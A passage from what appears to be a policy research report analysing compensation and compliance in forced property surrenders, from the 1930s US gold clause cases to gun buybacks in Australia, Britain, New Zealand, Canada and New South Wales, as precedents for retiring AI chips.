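Hughes assumed, for argument's sake, that the Treasury should have given Nortz the coin. Nortz had no licence to hold gold, so he could not have exported or traded the coin and would have had to return it at once for the same number of dollars. The dollar also still had its old gold content on 17 January, two weeks before the devaluation, so by law the notes were equal to the coin. The price of $33.43 did not help him because he could not lawfully sell in any market that paid it.

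Nortz's lawyers had argued that on the day he surrendered his certificates, the government was buying newly mined American gold at $34.45 an ounce. They also pointed out that the government had taken the entire output of many factories in the First World War, and asked whether it could have set its own price then because nobody else was allowed to buy. Hughes did not address this comparison.

Hughes also left open whether the surrender order was a taking under the Fifth Amendment. The Court of Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, had asked this question. Nortz accepted that Congress could compel him to deliver the certificates, so he and the government disagreed only about the payment. The Court of Claims could not hear a case for nominal damages, a token sum for someone whose rights have been breached without loss. Once Hughes found no loss, he called the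 question about the taking "academic". The U.S. Court of Claims' *Nortz* (1936) records that the case was dismissed.

### Perry: a broken promise and no damages

The third case concerned a $10,000 Liberty Bond, which the government had sold in 1918 with a promise to repay in gold coin "of the present standard of value". The Treasury called in the bond for repayment in April 1934, after the devaluation. Perry, its owner, demanded $16,931.25, and the Treasury offered $10,000.

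Hughes ruled that Congress had exceeded its powers here. It could override private contracts that obstructed its control of money, but not promises the government itself had made in order to borrow. The U.S. Supreme Court still refused to award Perry anything, because a person who sues for breach of contract can recover only what the breach cost him. Perry had presented his bond after the devaluation, so Hughes could not repeat his point about the two weeks before it. Instead he considered what the gold coin would have been worth to Perry for the purposes the law allowed, which in practice meant spending it in the United States. Perry had not tried to show that his $10,000 bought any less than the coin would have. Hughes wrote that paying him more would be "an unjustified enrichment".

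On that reasoning, a bondholder who could prove that prices had risen might have had a claim. Justice Harlan Stone, who cast the fifth vote against Perry, refused to join this part of the opinion. He thought Congress's power over money had freed the government from liability, and he saw no use in assuring Perry of a right without giving him a remedy. Eight of the nine justices, including the four dissenters, believed Congress could not cancel the promise in the bond, but five believed Perry should get nothing more. The Court later also ruled against bondholders who, after the Treasury had called in their bonds, refused paper money and demanded the interest due on their coupons.

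### The charge of confiscation

Justice McReynolds wrote a single dissent for all the *Gold Clause Cases*, joined by Justices Van Devanter, Sutherland and Butler. He charged the government with "confiscation of property rights and repudiation of national obligations". The dissenters questioned only the refusal to pay the gold's value, not the order to hand it in. McReynolds argued that the government had made it illegal to hold gold and could not use its own ban as proof that its creditors had lost nothing. He compared the government to a debtor who puts his assets out of his creditors' reach.

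Two facts supported him. In 1926 the Secretary of the Treasury had described gold certificates as "mere 'warehouse receipts'" for gold, though Hughes held that they were currency and that the Secretary's description could not change their legal character. And in June 1934 Congress had agreed to compensate one creditor, the government of the Philippines, then an American territory. It authorised a credit of $23,862,750.78 for the increased value, in the new dollars, of the gold equivalent of that government's deposits in American banks.

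The majority reasoned that a gold coin never fully belonged to its owner in the way that other goods do. Hughes relied on *Ling Su Fan v. United States*, a Philippine case about a ban on exporting silver coins, which were worth more as metal in Hong Kong than as money in Manila. The Supreme Court had upheld the ban, reasoning that part of a coin's value comes from the law that makes it money, so the law can also limit what the owner does with it. On this view, Nortz and Perry had never had a right to sell gold coins abroad at the world price, so the government had not taken that right.

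McReynolds accepted the precedent but argued that the power to stop coins from leaving the country did not entitle the government to make their owners deliver them "and accept whatever was offered". He had a point, because a surrender order, unlike an export ban, takes the coin from its owner. For someone who would only have spent the coin within the country, however, a $20 note was as good as a $20 coin. The majority's argument is weaker for owners who were keeping gold to protect themselves against losses from a devaluation, which the government refused to cover.

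### Uebersee: payment after the devaluation

A federal appeals court soon applied the ruling to a case where the loss was easier to see. *Uebersee Finanz-Korporation Aktien Gesellschaft v. Rosen* (Hand, 1936) concerned a Swiss company that had bought $1,250,000 in American $20 coins in February 1933 and stored them with a New York firm. The coins would have been worth more than $2,100,000 in Switzerland. The company applied for a licence to export them in May 1933, and the Treasury refused. Government lawyers agreed that the April surrender order did not apply to foreign owners outside the United States, but the separate ban on exports kept the coins in New York.

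In May 1935 the Treasury ordered the firm to deliver the gold at face value. The firm had begun loading it onto a truck when the company went to court to stop the delivery. Judge Augustus Hand and his colleagues ruled for the government. The Gold Reserve Act covered gold in any form, whoever owned it, and Hand considered it "entirely clear" from the Nortz case that face value was lawful compensation.

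This took the Nortz ruling further than Hughes had. One of his two reasons had been that the government had not yet devalued the dollar. By May 1935 the devaluation was 15 months old, which left only his other reason, that an owner who cannot lawfully sell abroad loses nothing by receiving the domestic price. By the company's valuation, the government saved at least $850,000 on that reason alone.

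The company did not forfeit its gold, because the Treasury offered to pay. The Gold Reserve Act also allowed the government to seize illegally held gold without payment and collect a penalty of twice its value. Hand thought it incredible that officials could punish people for going to court in good faith to test their rights. The government used the forfeiture power in other cases, including against a small quantity of scrap gold in *United States v. 71.41 Ounces Gold Filled Scrap* (Manton, 1938).

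### How much depended on gold being money

Much of the reasoning in these cases would not work for ordinary goods. A $20 coin has its price stamped on it, so the government could claim to be exchanging one form of money for another. Its lawyers argued in the Nortz case that Congress could therefore fix the payment. A truck or a computer has no face value, so if the owner and the government disagree about its price, a court has to settle it. Woolsey, who upheld Congress's power to take gold, also thought that just compensation was for judges to decide.

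Norman's lawyers used a similar contrast to attack the government's case. Congress sets weights and measures as well as the value of money, they argued, but nobody would think it could let a seller who had promised a bushel of wheat deliver half a bushel. The majority avoided this problem by treating the bond as a promise of money, which it could not have done with a contract for the goods themselves.

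The Court's inference that owners lose nothing when the market is closed is the part of its reasoning that applies most easily to other property. Suppose a company owns a generator worth $50,000. Congress bans the sale and export of generators, then orders owners to surrender them for $30,000 each. By Hughes's reasoning in Nortz, the company loses nothing, because the government is the only lawful buyer and has paid its own price. This reasoning works only if the government can close the market without paying for the value this destroys. The Court held that it could do so for coins because they were money. For a generator, the government would need another justification, such as the danger of leaving it in private hands, and whether that would be enough depends on modern takings law.

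Later accounts of the cases suggest two views of how widely a court might apply them. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Gold Clause Cases*, they were almost the only decisions before 1937 in which the Supreme Court upheld New Deal laws. This suggests that Congress's power over money made the difference, since the same justices struck down other emergency laws. Constituting America's *Gold Clause Cases* emphasises the pressure on the Court. In this account, the justices were privately horrified that the government might repudiate part of its debt, but a narrow majority still found a way to rule in its favour. If the emergency was decisive, judges in another one might use the same reasoning for goods other than money. The opinions give more support to the first view, because they refer repeatedly to the special status of coin and currency.

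Gold bars are the hardest case because they had no face value and were not legal tender. Woolsey admitted that *Ling Su Fan* was about coins but thought it "not a long step" to bullion, which the government could turn into coins. Neither the three Supreme Court cases nor *Uebersee* concerned an owner who had surrendered bars, so the justices never decided what the government owed to someone in Campbell's position, whose property was closest to an ordinary commodity.

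Woolsey's account of eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use in return for payment, covered "all kinds of property without exception", not only money. Under it, the government did not have to pay in advance or begin a formal court proceeding before taking property. The court in *United States v. Finn* later cited the ruling in Campbell by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York for the point that the form of a taking does not matter. The requirement that the right official issue the order would also apply to the surrender of any kind of goods, and owners who obeyed an order from the wrong official could again have no enforceable claim to payment.

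## How many guns came in when governments banned them and paid for them?

The gun buybacks in Australia, Britain, New Zealand and Canada are the closest modern precedents for a forced retirement of AI chips, because each government wanted to take lawful property out of use permanently. Officials generally tried to pay close to the market price, and they did not raise the price after collecting the guns, as Roosevelt did with gold in 1934. They seldom knew how many guns their bans covered, so estimates of the compliance rate for the same programme can differ by a factor of two or more.

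### Australia, 1996–97

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks the federal and state governments agreed to ban self-loading rifles, which reload themselves after each shot, and self-loading and pump-action shotguns. They also agreed to license gun owners and register guns in every state. The buyback of the banned guns ended on 30 September 1997.

*Australia*, Reuter and Mouzos's chapter on the scheme and the five years after it, describes how the payments worked. An expert committee drew up a list of fair market values, and every state used the same list so that owners could not shop around for a better price. The federal government raised the money through an extra levy of 0.2 per cent for national health insurance. Owners with permits could also hand in guns they had failed to register. People who handed in unlicensed guns under the amnesty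 avoided prosecution but received no payment.

Australian owners handed in 643,726 banned guns, and the government spent about A$320 million, or roughly A$500 a gun. Later official totals were 659,940 guns and A$359.6 million, although the payments listed for individual states add up to only about A$325 million. The A$50 million paid to gun dealers may account for some of the gap. The government collected more guns in a year than Australia had imported in the ten years to 1997, which was about 567,000, and the country made almost none for private buyers.

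Most of the guns handed in were not the kind people associate with massacres. In Victoria, the only Australian state with a breakdown by type, nearly half were small-calibre rifles, almost all the rest were shotguns, and only 204 were automatic weapons. A compliance rate based on the number of guns counts a small-calibre rifle the same as an automatic weapon.

The usual estimate is that the buyback collected between 40 and 80 per cent of the banned guns. Reuter and Mouzos took this range from existing estimates, which differ because people disagreed about how many banned guns Australians owned in June 1996. If the 643,726 guns collected were 80 per cent of the total, Australians had owned about 805,000 and kept about 160,000. If they were 40 per cent, Australians had owned about 1.6 million and kept nearly a million.

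Nobody could settle the question from records, because no national figures on registered guns were published until 2001. Even the total number of guns, banned or not, was a guess. A Newspoll survey suggested that Australians owned about 2.5 million guns after the buyback, which would mean about 3.2 million before it. Gun Control Australia, a campaign group, used 4.25 million, building on an academic estimate that was about twenty years old. Others said 11 million, a figure with no known origin. On the survey's numbers, the buyback removed 20 per cent of all Australia's guns. This is not a compliance rate, because most guns remained legal.

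Victoria already had a gun register, so its surrender rate can be checked more closely. The register listed 750,000 guns, of which 220,000 fell into the newly banned classes. Owners handed in about 168,000 of those 220,000, or 76 per cent, though Reuter and Mouzos give the rate as about 70 per cent. Some of the 52,000 registered guns that did not come in were probably still lawful, because farmers could keep some of the banned types for their work. Victorians also handed in about 42,000 banned guns that had never been registered. Counting these with the registered guns would overstate the rate, at 95 per cent. The share of unregistered guns that came in is unknown because the size of that stock is unknown.

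The estimates for other states are rougher. Police in Tasmania thought that owners had handed in 90 per cent of the banned guns there, while Gun Control Australia suggested that the share in New South Wales and Queensland might have been only 50 per cent. If those rates are right, and if Victoria's 70 per cent held for its unregistered guns too, owners in the four states had about 908,000 banned guns and handed in about 529,000 of them, or 58 per cent. These states account for four-fifths of all the guns handed in, so a national rate of around 60 per cent is a reasonable guess, but it relies on a police force's assessment of its own work and a campaign group's estimates.

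Tasmanians handed in 6,400 guns for every 100,000 people and residents of New South Wales 2,400. But Tasmanians may have owned more guns, so these rates are not much help in estimating what share of the banned guns came in.

Newspoll asked people directly, and about 573,000 said they had handed in a gun in the year before July 1997, which fits the official count reasonably well. About three-quarters of those who had owned an illegal gun when the new laws came in said they no longer had any. Reuter and Mouzos distrust that answer, since people had good reason not to admit to a pollster that they were breaking a popular new law.

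Guns continued to appear in later amnesties. In 2001 owners in New South Wales handed in 5,772 guns over four months and registered another 72,000. The registered guns must have been legal types, so they show that many people had ignored the registration rules but are little help in estimating how many banned guns were left.

### Britain, 1997

Britain had banned guns on a smaller scale a decade earlier. After a massacre at Hungerford in 1987, Parliament prohibited certain self-loading and pump-action rifles and shotguns, and owners handed in about 3,500 rifles and carbines for around £600,000. After another massacre, at Dunblane in 1996, it prohibited handguns of .22 calibre and above and again offered compensation.

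The 1997 scheme brought in more than 162,000 handguns and 700 tons of ammunition, according to the Home Office figures that Reuter and Mouzos cite. Owners received about £90 million, or roughly £555 a handgun if none of the money was for ammunition. Administration cost another £8 million, including grants to police forces.

A 1998 count by Wilkins and Addicott is lower, at about 135,000. It consists of 110,382 large-calibre handguns and 24,620 smaller ones that owners gave up because they expected a further ban. The higher count of 162,000 probably includes Scotland as well as England and Wales, because Reuter and Mouzos write that Australia bought back five times as many guns as England and Wales, which fits 135,000 but not 162,000.

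British owners needed a police certificate for each of these guns, so the state should have known how many the ban covered. But the figures Reuter and Mouzos give do not separate handguns from rifles, so we cannot calculate a compliance rate from them. The number of guns on certificates fell by 109,000, from 414,000 in 1996 to 305,000 a year later. That fall is very close to the number of large-calibre handguns in the lower count, which suggests that the guns police collected did leave the register. It does not show how many handguns were among the remaining 305,000, or how many handguns people owned without a certificate.

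### New Zealand, 2019

On 15 March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's parliament passed a ban less than a month later. It covered mainly self-loading rifles, along with large magazines and certain parts. Owners had from 20 June to 20 December to comply.

*Implementing the firearms buy-back and amnesty scheme* (2020), a review by the Office of the Auditor-General, the country's public spending watchdog, explains how the prices were set. The accounting firm KPMG worked out what each make and model had sold for just before the attack. Owners received 95 per cent of this base price for a new or nearly new gun, 70 per cent for a used one and 25 per cent for one in poor condition. Assessors judged 58 per cent of the guns to be new or nearly new and 2 per cent to be in poor condition. Only people with a valid gun licence could claim payment. About 9 per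 cent of the guns came in under the amnesty, without payment.

Owners could instead pay a police-approved gunsmith to alter a gun permanently, with a subsidy of up to NZ$300, or apply for permission to keep it for a purpose such as pest control. By 13 February 2020, owners had handed in or altered 61,332 guns. Police were still processing applications from 1,208 people or firms to have guns altered and from 1,022 to keep them. They described all their figures as provisional.

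The police never counted the banned guns in private hands. They took an estimate of all the guns in the country and guessed what share of each type the ban covered. Their March 2019 estimate began with 13,175 military-style guns, for which they had records. They added 5 to 20 per cent of an estimated 758,811 rifles and 1 to 2 per cent of an estimated 379,405 shotguns, for a total of between 54,910 and 172,525. Two weeks later they used 5 to 20 per cent of a round 1.2 million guns instead, or between 60,000 and 240,000.

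| Estimate | Lowest stock | Rate | Highest stock | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police, 20 March 2019 | 54,910 | 112% | 172,525 | 36% |
| Police, 2 April 2019 | 60,000 | 102% | 240,000 | 26% |
| KPMG, 7 June 2019 | 56,021 | 109% | 173,636 | 35% |

Each rate in the table is the 61,332 guns that owners handed in or altered as a share of one estimate. All three low estimates were too low, because they are smaller than this count. The count is consistent with compliance rates from about one in four to nearly complete.

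This uncertainty arose because New Zealand had stopped registering most guns decades before. The police used to keep a register, but a check found that 66 per cent of its entries were wrong in some respect, and officials decided that keeping it on paper cost more than it was worth. From 1983 New Zealand licensed owners instead. A licence showed that its holder was fit to own guns, but for most types there was no record of how many he had.

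The New Zealand Institute of Economic Research, which the police hired to review the estimates, concluded that even a large investment would not have produced a reliable number. It had some confidence in the total number of guns but very little in the share that was newly illegal. Customs categories did not match the ban, and owners could change a gun's legal category with a simple change of parts. For example, fitting a large magazine to an ordinary self-loading rifle made it a military-style weapon.

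Police had much better information on guns that were already classed as military-style when the law changed, because owners had needed a special licence endorsement for them since 1992. Even so, the recorded total varied from 13,175 to 15,037 at different times. Owners had handed in 10,009 by 20 February 2020, or 67 per cent of the highest total. Another 4,211 were held by owners or dealers whose applications police had not finished processing. Including these raises the rate to 95 per cent and leaves 817 guns for police to trace. The Auditor-General uses the higher figure to say that owners had given up or accounted for most of these guns, which is fair, although owners with pending applications had not yet complied. Police had by then decided 728 applications to keep banned guns of all kinds, and had refused 117 of them.

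Excluding the military-style guns gives a rough idea of how the scheme did where the police had no records. Owners handed in or altered about 51,300 other guns, which is 32 per cent of the roughly 159,000 that existed on KPMG's high estimate. On its low estimate there were fewer than 42,000, which is impossible because owners handed in or altered more than that.

By 20 December 2019 the government had paid NZ$102 million in compensation. The police expected the final bill to be about NZ$120 million, or just under NZ$2,000 for each gun, including the magazines and parts that came with it. Parliament had set aside NZ$150 million on the assumption that owners would hand in every banned gun. The police therefore expected to spend 80 per cent of the budget, but that figure depends as much on the average price of the guns as on how many came in, so it is not a compliance rate.

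Running the scheme cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the original estimate of NZ$18 million. Police held 605 collection events in halls and stadiums, and most events needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Police spent about NZ$9.4 million on computing services.

### Canada, 2020–26

In May 2020 the Canadian government banned more than 1,500 models of what it calls assault-style firearms, and further bans in December 2024 and March 2025 brought the number above 2,500. It opened the compensation program to businesses first, and its *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* records 12,195 guns claimed by 30 April 2025. A second round for businesses, announced in the government's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026), included the models banned in 2024 and 2025 and closed on 4 June 2026. Individuals had from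 19 January to 31 March 2026 to declare their guns, almost six years after the first ban.

According to a government answer published on openparliament.ca, officials priced businesses' guns from the 2020 ban by comparing manufacturers' prices, Canadian and foreign retail prices, pricing guides and auction listings. They asked a trade association to confirm that the amounts reflected what businesses might have paid in 2020, and added C$250 a gun for packaging, processing and storing stock that nobody could sell. Individuals could either give up a gun for compensation or have it permanently deactivated and receive a flat payment.

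The most detailed figures come from the government's written answer to a Conservative member of Parliament, as reported by Juno News, an outlet that opposes the programme. Individuals had declared 68,793 guns by 9 June 2026, 67,512 for destruction and 1,281 for deactivation. That was 41 per cent of the 166,555 banned guns that the government estimated individuals had owned before the programme began.

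The same answer put the total for individuals and businesses at about 180,000, which leaves only about 13,400 guns for businesses. But businesses had already claimed 74,073 by 8 June, more than five times as many. Combining the two groups therefore gives a far better result.

| Guns counted | Number | Estimated stock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared by individuals | 68,793 | 166,555 | 41% |
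| Declared by individuals or claimed by businesses | 142,866 | 180,000 | 79% |
| The same guns, with the business stock raised to 74,073 | 142,866 | 240,628 | 59% |

The 79 per cent rate is misleading because it counts all the guns that businesses claimed but leaves about 60,600 of them out of the stock. Raising the business stock to match the number claimed lowers the rate to 59 per cent. Even that is a high estimate, because it assumes that businesses claimed every banned gun they had.

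The estimate for businesses was probably too low because it was out of date. Businesses claimed 12,195 guns in the first round, which covered only the 2020 ban, and that is close to the estimate of 13,400. They claimed more than 61,900 in the second round, after the ban had expanded. If officials made the same mistake with individuals, the estimate of 166,555 is also too low and the real share is below 41 per cent.

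Other estimates of how many of the guns individuals own give different rates. Juno News reports that the government had earlier given a range of 125,000 to 175,000, which would make the share between 39 and 55 per cent. CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026), a Canadian Press report, compares the declarations with the 136,000 guns for which the government had set money aside. That gives a final share of 51 per cent, but officials may not have budgeted for everyone to take part. Mauser, a retired professor who opposes the ban, estimates in the opinion article *Ottawa is spending billions to disarm law-abiding Canadians* that individuals own up to 500,000 of the guns, which would reduce the share to as little as 14 per cent.

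None of these rates measures how many guns the government has actually received from individuals. A declaration is a claim for payment, and the owner still has to bring in the gun for officials to check that it qualifies. The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), a news release of 9 June, reported that "over 142,000" guns had been "declared, collected, or destroyed". That total combines guns still held by their owners with guns that officials had already destroyed. The government promised to publish final totals after the programme ended.

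Payments give a rough idea of the number collected since then. Rebel News, another outlet hostile to the programme, reported in *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* that federal spending records list C$58,361,966 for individuals, dated 29 to 30 September 2026. Businesses had received about C$96.1 million for their 74,073 guns, or C$1,297 each. If individuals received the same on average, the payment would have covered about 45,000 guns, or 27 per cent of the government's estimate of the stock. If the business average included the C$250 handling payment and individuals received that much less, it would have covered about 56,000, or 33 per cent. Individuals' guns may have been cheaper or more expensive than those from shops, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

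It is also too early to call any of the figures a compliance rate. Western Standard did so with the 41 per cent, but that is the share of guns whose owners asked for compensation in a ten-week period. The Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 ban, and the government has extended the amnesty until 90 days after its ruling, expected in 2027. Until the amnesty ends, owners can comply without taking part in the programme by deactivating a gun at their own expense, exporting it or handing it to the police without compensation.

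The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) shows that by 31 March owners had declared 27,487 guns in Ontario, 15,600 in British Columbia, 9,801 in Quebec and 7,334 in Alberta, whose government is not taking part in the programme. There are no estimates of the total number of these guns in each province.

The government allocated C$248.6 million of the programme's C$742 million budget to compensation, and the payments above come to about C$155 million. Mauser cites a much higher figure, C$1.8 billion for administration alone, which he attributes to the government. Dhaliwal (2026) reports in *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?* that the public safety minister said on 27 October that the programme was nearing its end. Rebel News also found an agreement to fund British Columbia's part in the work until March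 2027, so collection may last longer in some places.

### New South Wales, from November 2026

On 14 December 2025 an attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 15 people. The state of New South Wales then limited how many guns a person may own. Recreational hunters may have up to four, while farmers, sport shooters and some other groups may generally have up to ten. The state also moved some types of gun into stricter legal classes.

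The Prime Minister of Australia's *NSW first to get national gun buyback underway* lists fixed payments for the first phase, from A$450 for an air rifle to A$1,000 for a revolver or centrefire rifle. A second phase in early 2027 will pay up to A$10,000 for guns worth more than A$3,000. The federal and state governments are splitting the cost of compensation equally.

The buyback opened on 2 November 2026. Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026), citing the state's police minister, reported that owners had surrendered 1,949 guns by 1 December and had applied to hand in another 8,946. The state estimates that its new rules affect up to 274,000 registered guns, about 24 per cent of those on its register, and about 50,000 licence holders. Owners had therefore handed in 0.7 per cent of the 274,000 by 1 December, a share that would rise to 4 per cent if everyone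 who had applied followed through.

These figures are a very poor guide to the final result, because the scheme runs for a year and only six police stations took guns in the first month. UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*, summarising a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, notes that owners had booked every available appointment. The first month's total therefore mostly reflects how many guns those stations could process. Another 34 stations joined on 1 December, and Orange City Life's *Thousands of guns to be handed over as buyback starts* reports that a further 146 are due by February. To collect all 274,000 guns within the year, police would need to take in about 22,800 a month, nearly twelve times the number in November.

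Owners also tend to act late. New Zealand's police received more guns towards the end of their scheme. In Canada, individuals made about a quarter of their declarations in the last eight days, when the total rose from just over 51,000 guns to more than 67,000.

Another reason for caution is that existing owners do not yet have to surrender anything. UA.News reports that the new limits already apply to people buying guns, but that the government is still finalising the rules for those who already own them. For now the scheme is a voluntary buyback ahead of an expected ban, and owners waiting to see whether they qualify for an exemption are not breaking the law.

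The register gives a more accurate count of the guns covered than New Zealand or Canada had, but 274,000 is still a maximum. The limit applies to each owner, as the $100 gold allowance did in 1933, so a hunter with six rifles might not have to surrender any if the final rules let him sell two to a licensed relative who has none. Exemptions would reduce the total further.

Orange City Life puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Buying all 274,000 guns at the fixed prices would cost between A$123 million and A$274 million, not counting the higher payments in the second phase or the grants to gun dealers.

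### The programmes compared

The table uses the most defensible figures for each programme. The stock for Australia is the one that the published range of rates implies.

| Programme | Guns | Estimated covered stock | Rate | Paid to owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | 643,726 handed in | 805,000 to 1.6 million | 40–80% | about A$320 million |
| Britain, 1997 | 162,000 handed in | not available | not available | about £90 million |
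| New Zealand, 2019, all banned guns | 61,332 handed in or altered | 54,910 to 240,000 | 26% to nearly all | about NZ$120 million (forecast) |
| New Zealand, 2019, recorded military-style guns | 10,009 handed in | 15,037 | 67%, or 95% with pending cases | included above |
| Canada, individuals, to June 2026 | 68,793 declared | 166,555 | 41% declared | C$58.4 million by the end of September |
| Canada, businesses, to June 2026 | 74,073 claimed | 13,400 (too low) | not available | C$96.1 million |
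| New South Wales, first month | 1,949 handed in | up to 274,000 | 0.7%, with 11 months left | A$450 to A$1,000 a gun |

New Zealand spent far more per gun on administration than Britain did. It spent NZ$35 million, or about NZ$570 for each gun handed in or altered, while Britain spent £8 million, or about £50 per gun. Part of the difference may be due to accounting, since the New Zealand figure includes police staff time and the British one may not. New Zealand's police also had to price hundreds of models and their parts, and track every item until they destroyed it.

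Voluntary buybacks collected a much smaller share of the guns in circulation. Reuter and Mouzos describe a scheme in the Pittsburgh area that offered gift certificates worth $25 to $50 and collected 7,184 guns in eight years. They also cite an estimate that American buybacks remove at most 2 per cent of the local stock. Australia removed about 20 per cent of all its guns in a year. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the ban because Australia also paid several times as much per gun and had a far larger budget.

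Surrender rates were highest where police had a record of each gun. In Victoria, owners handed in about 70 to 76 per cent of the registered banned guns. In New Zealand, they had handed in 67 per cent of the recorded military-style guns and applied for decisions on most of the rest. In the gold recall, hoarders on the government's lists also responded far better than everyone else. But the records may not be the whole cause. People who register a gun or apply for a special licence have already shown they are willing to follow gun laws, so registering everyone else's guns before a ban might not produce the same rates.

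## What made owners hand property in or hold on to it?

Records may help explain why some programmes did better than others, but so may payment, fear of punishment, doubts about whether a ban would last, and the attitude of local governments. The cases are few and differ in many ways. Australia paid owners, acted after a massacre that shocked the country and finished collecting within 18 months. Connecticut, which told owners of some rifles to register them in 2013, paid nothing, took nothing away and made little effort to find people who ignored the law. If Australians complied more often, any of these differences could be the reason.

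### Payment

In December 2018 the US government banned bump stocks, attachments that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. It offered no payment, and owners had until late March 2019 to destroy them or hand them in. The Washington Times (2019) obtained records showing that by 4 April people had given 680 to the ATF, the federal firearms agency. The government had estimated that between 280,000 and 520,000 were in circulation, so the agency received at most about one in 400. The compliance rate is unknown, because owners could also destroy a bump stock at home or give it to local police, and nobody counted those.

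One state, Washington, paid owners $150 for each bump stock, the bottom of the usual retail range of $150 to $250. PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* reports that the $150,000 fund ran out within weeks. It bought about 1,000 devices. If Washington's residents owned bump stocks in proportion to their share of the US population, about 2.3 per cent, they had between 6,400 and 12,000, and the state collected 8 to 16 per cent of them. On either estimate of the national total, that is more than 60 times the share that the ATF received.

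This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because the same federal ban and penalties applied everywhere. But some of the people who took the $150 would have complied anyway by destroying the device themselves.

RW Arms, the largest supplier of bump stocks, gave up its entire remaining inventory without compensation. PBS put it at 60,000 devices and The Washington Times at more than 73,000. At retail prices, 60,000 devices were worth between $9 million and $15 million. The company had advertised them on its website until the ban took effect, so it could hardly have denied having them. It also had a business to protect and no lawful customers left for the devices.

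New Jersey's ban on magazines holding more than ten rounds, which took effect on 10 December 2018, produced an even lower count. Reason's *Gun Owners Don't Seem Eager to Comply* (2018) reports that a state police sergeant answered "zero" when asked how many magazines the force had received. Buckeye Firearms Association's *NINE months since NJ magazine ban; ZERO magazines surrendered* reports that the number was still zero almost nine months later. A gun-rights activist estimated from sales figures that residents had owned at least two million.

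But the law also let owners alter a magazine, disable it or sell it to someone exempt from the ban, and the state did not track what local police received. One shooting range told News 12 New Jersey that it had a waiting list of more than four weeks for alterations. The zero shows that people rarely give up an item for nothing when they can lawfully alter it and keep it, but it is weak evidence of how many obeyed.

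Registration laws are a better test of how much payment matters, because owners can keep the gun. If owners hold back mainly to avoid losing property without payment, most should register. In Connecticut, owners had applied to register about 50,000 rifles and other guns by the deadline (Haar 2014, *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*). The gun industry's trade association offered two ways to estimate the stock. Retailers had run 460,000 background checks on rifle buyers since 1998, and about a quarter of rifles sold were AR-15s, the most common type the law covered, which gives 115,000. An estimate based on national sales of rifles with large magazines gave 372,000. On these estimates, owners had applied to register between 13 and 43 per cent of the stock.

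New York did worse, with only 23,847 owners having registered guns by June 2015, according to The Trace's *Why the low turnout for New York's assault weapons registry* (2015). The trade association thought as many as a million New Yorkers owned a gun the law covered.

Just over 29,000 people in Illinois had registered nearly 69,000 weapons when the deadline passed at the end of 2023. Those people made up about 1 per cent of the state's 2.5 million licensed gun owners, according to NPR Illinois' *Most owners of assault-style weapons in Illinois appear not to have registered* (2024). Many licence holders presumably own only hunting rifles or pistols that the law doesn't cover, so the share of affected owners who registered was higher, but nobody knows by how much.

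| Unpaid law | What owners had to do | Recorded response | Estimated covered stock | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 1990 | Register | 7,000 guns | 300,000 guns | 2% |
| Connecticut, 2013 | Register | about 50,000 guns | 115,000 to 372,000 guns | 13–43% |
| New York, 2014 | Register | 23,847 owners | up to 1 million owners | 2% or more |
| Illinois, 2023 | Register | nearly 69,000 guns | not available | not available |
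| New Jersey, 2018 | Alter, disable, sell or surrender magazines | none received by state police | at least 2 million magazines | not available |
| Federal ban, 2019 | Destroy or surrender bump stocks | 680 received by the ATF | 280,000 to 520,000 devices | 0.1–0.2%, plus those destroyed |

The estimates of the stock in New York and Connecticut come from an industry that opposed these laws and had reason to prefer a large number. Even 43 per cent is a poor rate for a law that only required owners to fill in a form. Payment probably raises how many items people hand in, as it seems to have done in Washington, but these states show that many owners hold back even when they can keep their property.

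### Records and the owner's choice

An owner who ignores a surrender order keeps the item but risks punishment. If he cares only about the money and the item, he should hand it in when

payment > value of the item to him − (chance of punishment × cost of punishment).

In an invented example, a rifle is worth $1,500 to its owner and the government offers $1,000. Punishment would cost him $20,000, counting the fine, a lawyer and the loss of his gun licence. If nobody knows he has the rifle, he might put the chance of punishment at 0.5 per cent. If the police have its serial number and his address, he might put it at 30 per cent.

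| | Expected punishment | Value of keeping the rifle | If the government pays $1,000 | If it pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle on no list | $100 | $1,400 | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Rifle listed by serial number | $6,000 | −$4,500 | Hands it in | Hands it in |

The risk differs because police with a list don't have to search. An officer can ask for a specific rifle by number, and the owner must show it, prove that he sold or altered it, or admit an offence. If the rifle isn't on a list, the owner can keep it by doing nothing.

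The government could change the second owner's mind by paying him more than $1,400. It could also increase the punishment, but its cost to him would have to rise fivefold, to more than $100,000, because he thinks he will almost certainly get away with keeping his property. The bump stock ban, for example, combined a severe penalty with little enforcement. According to The Trace, owners risked a $250,000 fine and ten years in prison, but the first known federal prosecution came about six months after the ban took effect.

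The states were no more threatening. A Connecticut official said the state would not search for unregistered guns and that otherwise law-abiding people probably wouldn't get a felony conviction for a first offence. New Jersey police officers told the activist who investigated the magazine ban that they had discussed enforcing it only against people guilty of other crimes.

The same calculation could explain why people refuse to register guns they may lawfully keep. GBH's *Flouting the law some New Yorkers won't register guns* (2015) reported that critics of New York's law saw registration as the first step toward confiscation. Suppose the owner of the unlisted rifle thinks there is a one in five chance that the state will later demand it. He could then keep the rifle, which is worth $1,400 to him, only if he hadn't registered it. Registering therefore costs him a fifth of $1,400, or $280,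 if he expects no payment, and a fifth of $400, or $80, if he expects to get $1,000. The expected punishment for not registering is $100, so he registers only if he trusts the state to pay. On this account, whether owners expect payment affects compliance long before anyone hands anything in. The low registration counts fit this explanation, but they would also fit indifference or ignorance of the law.

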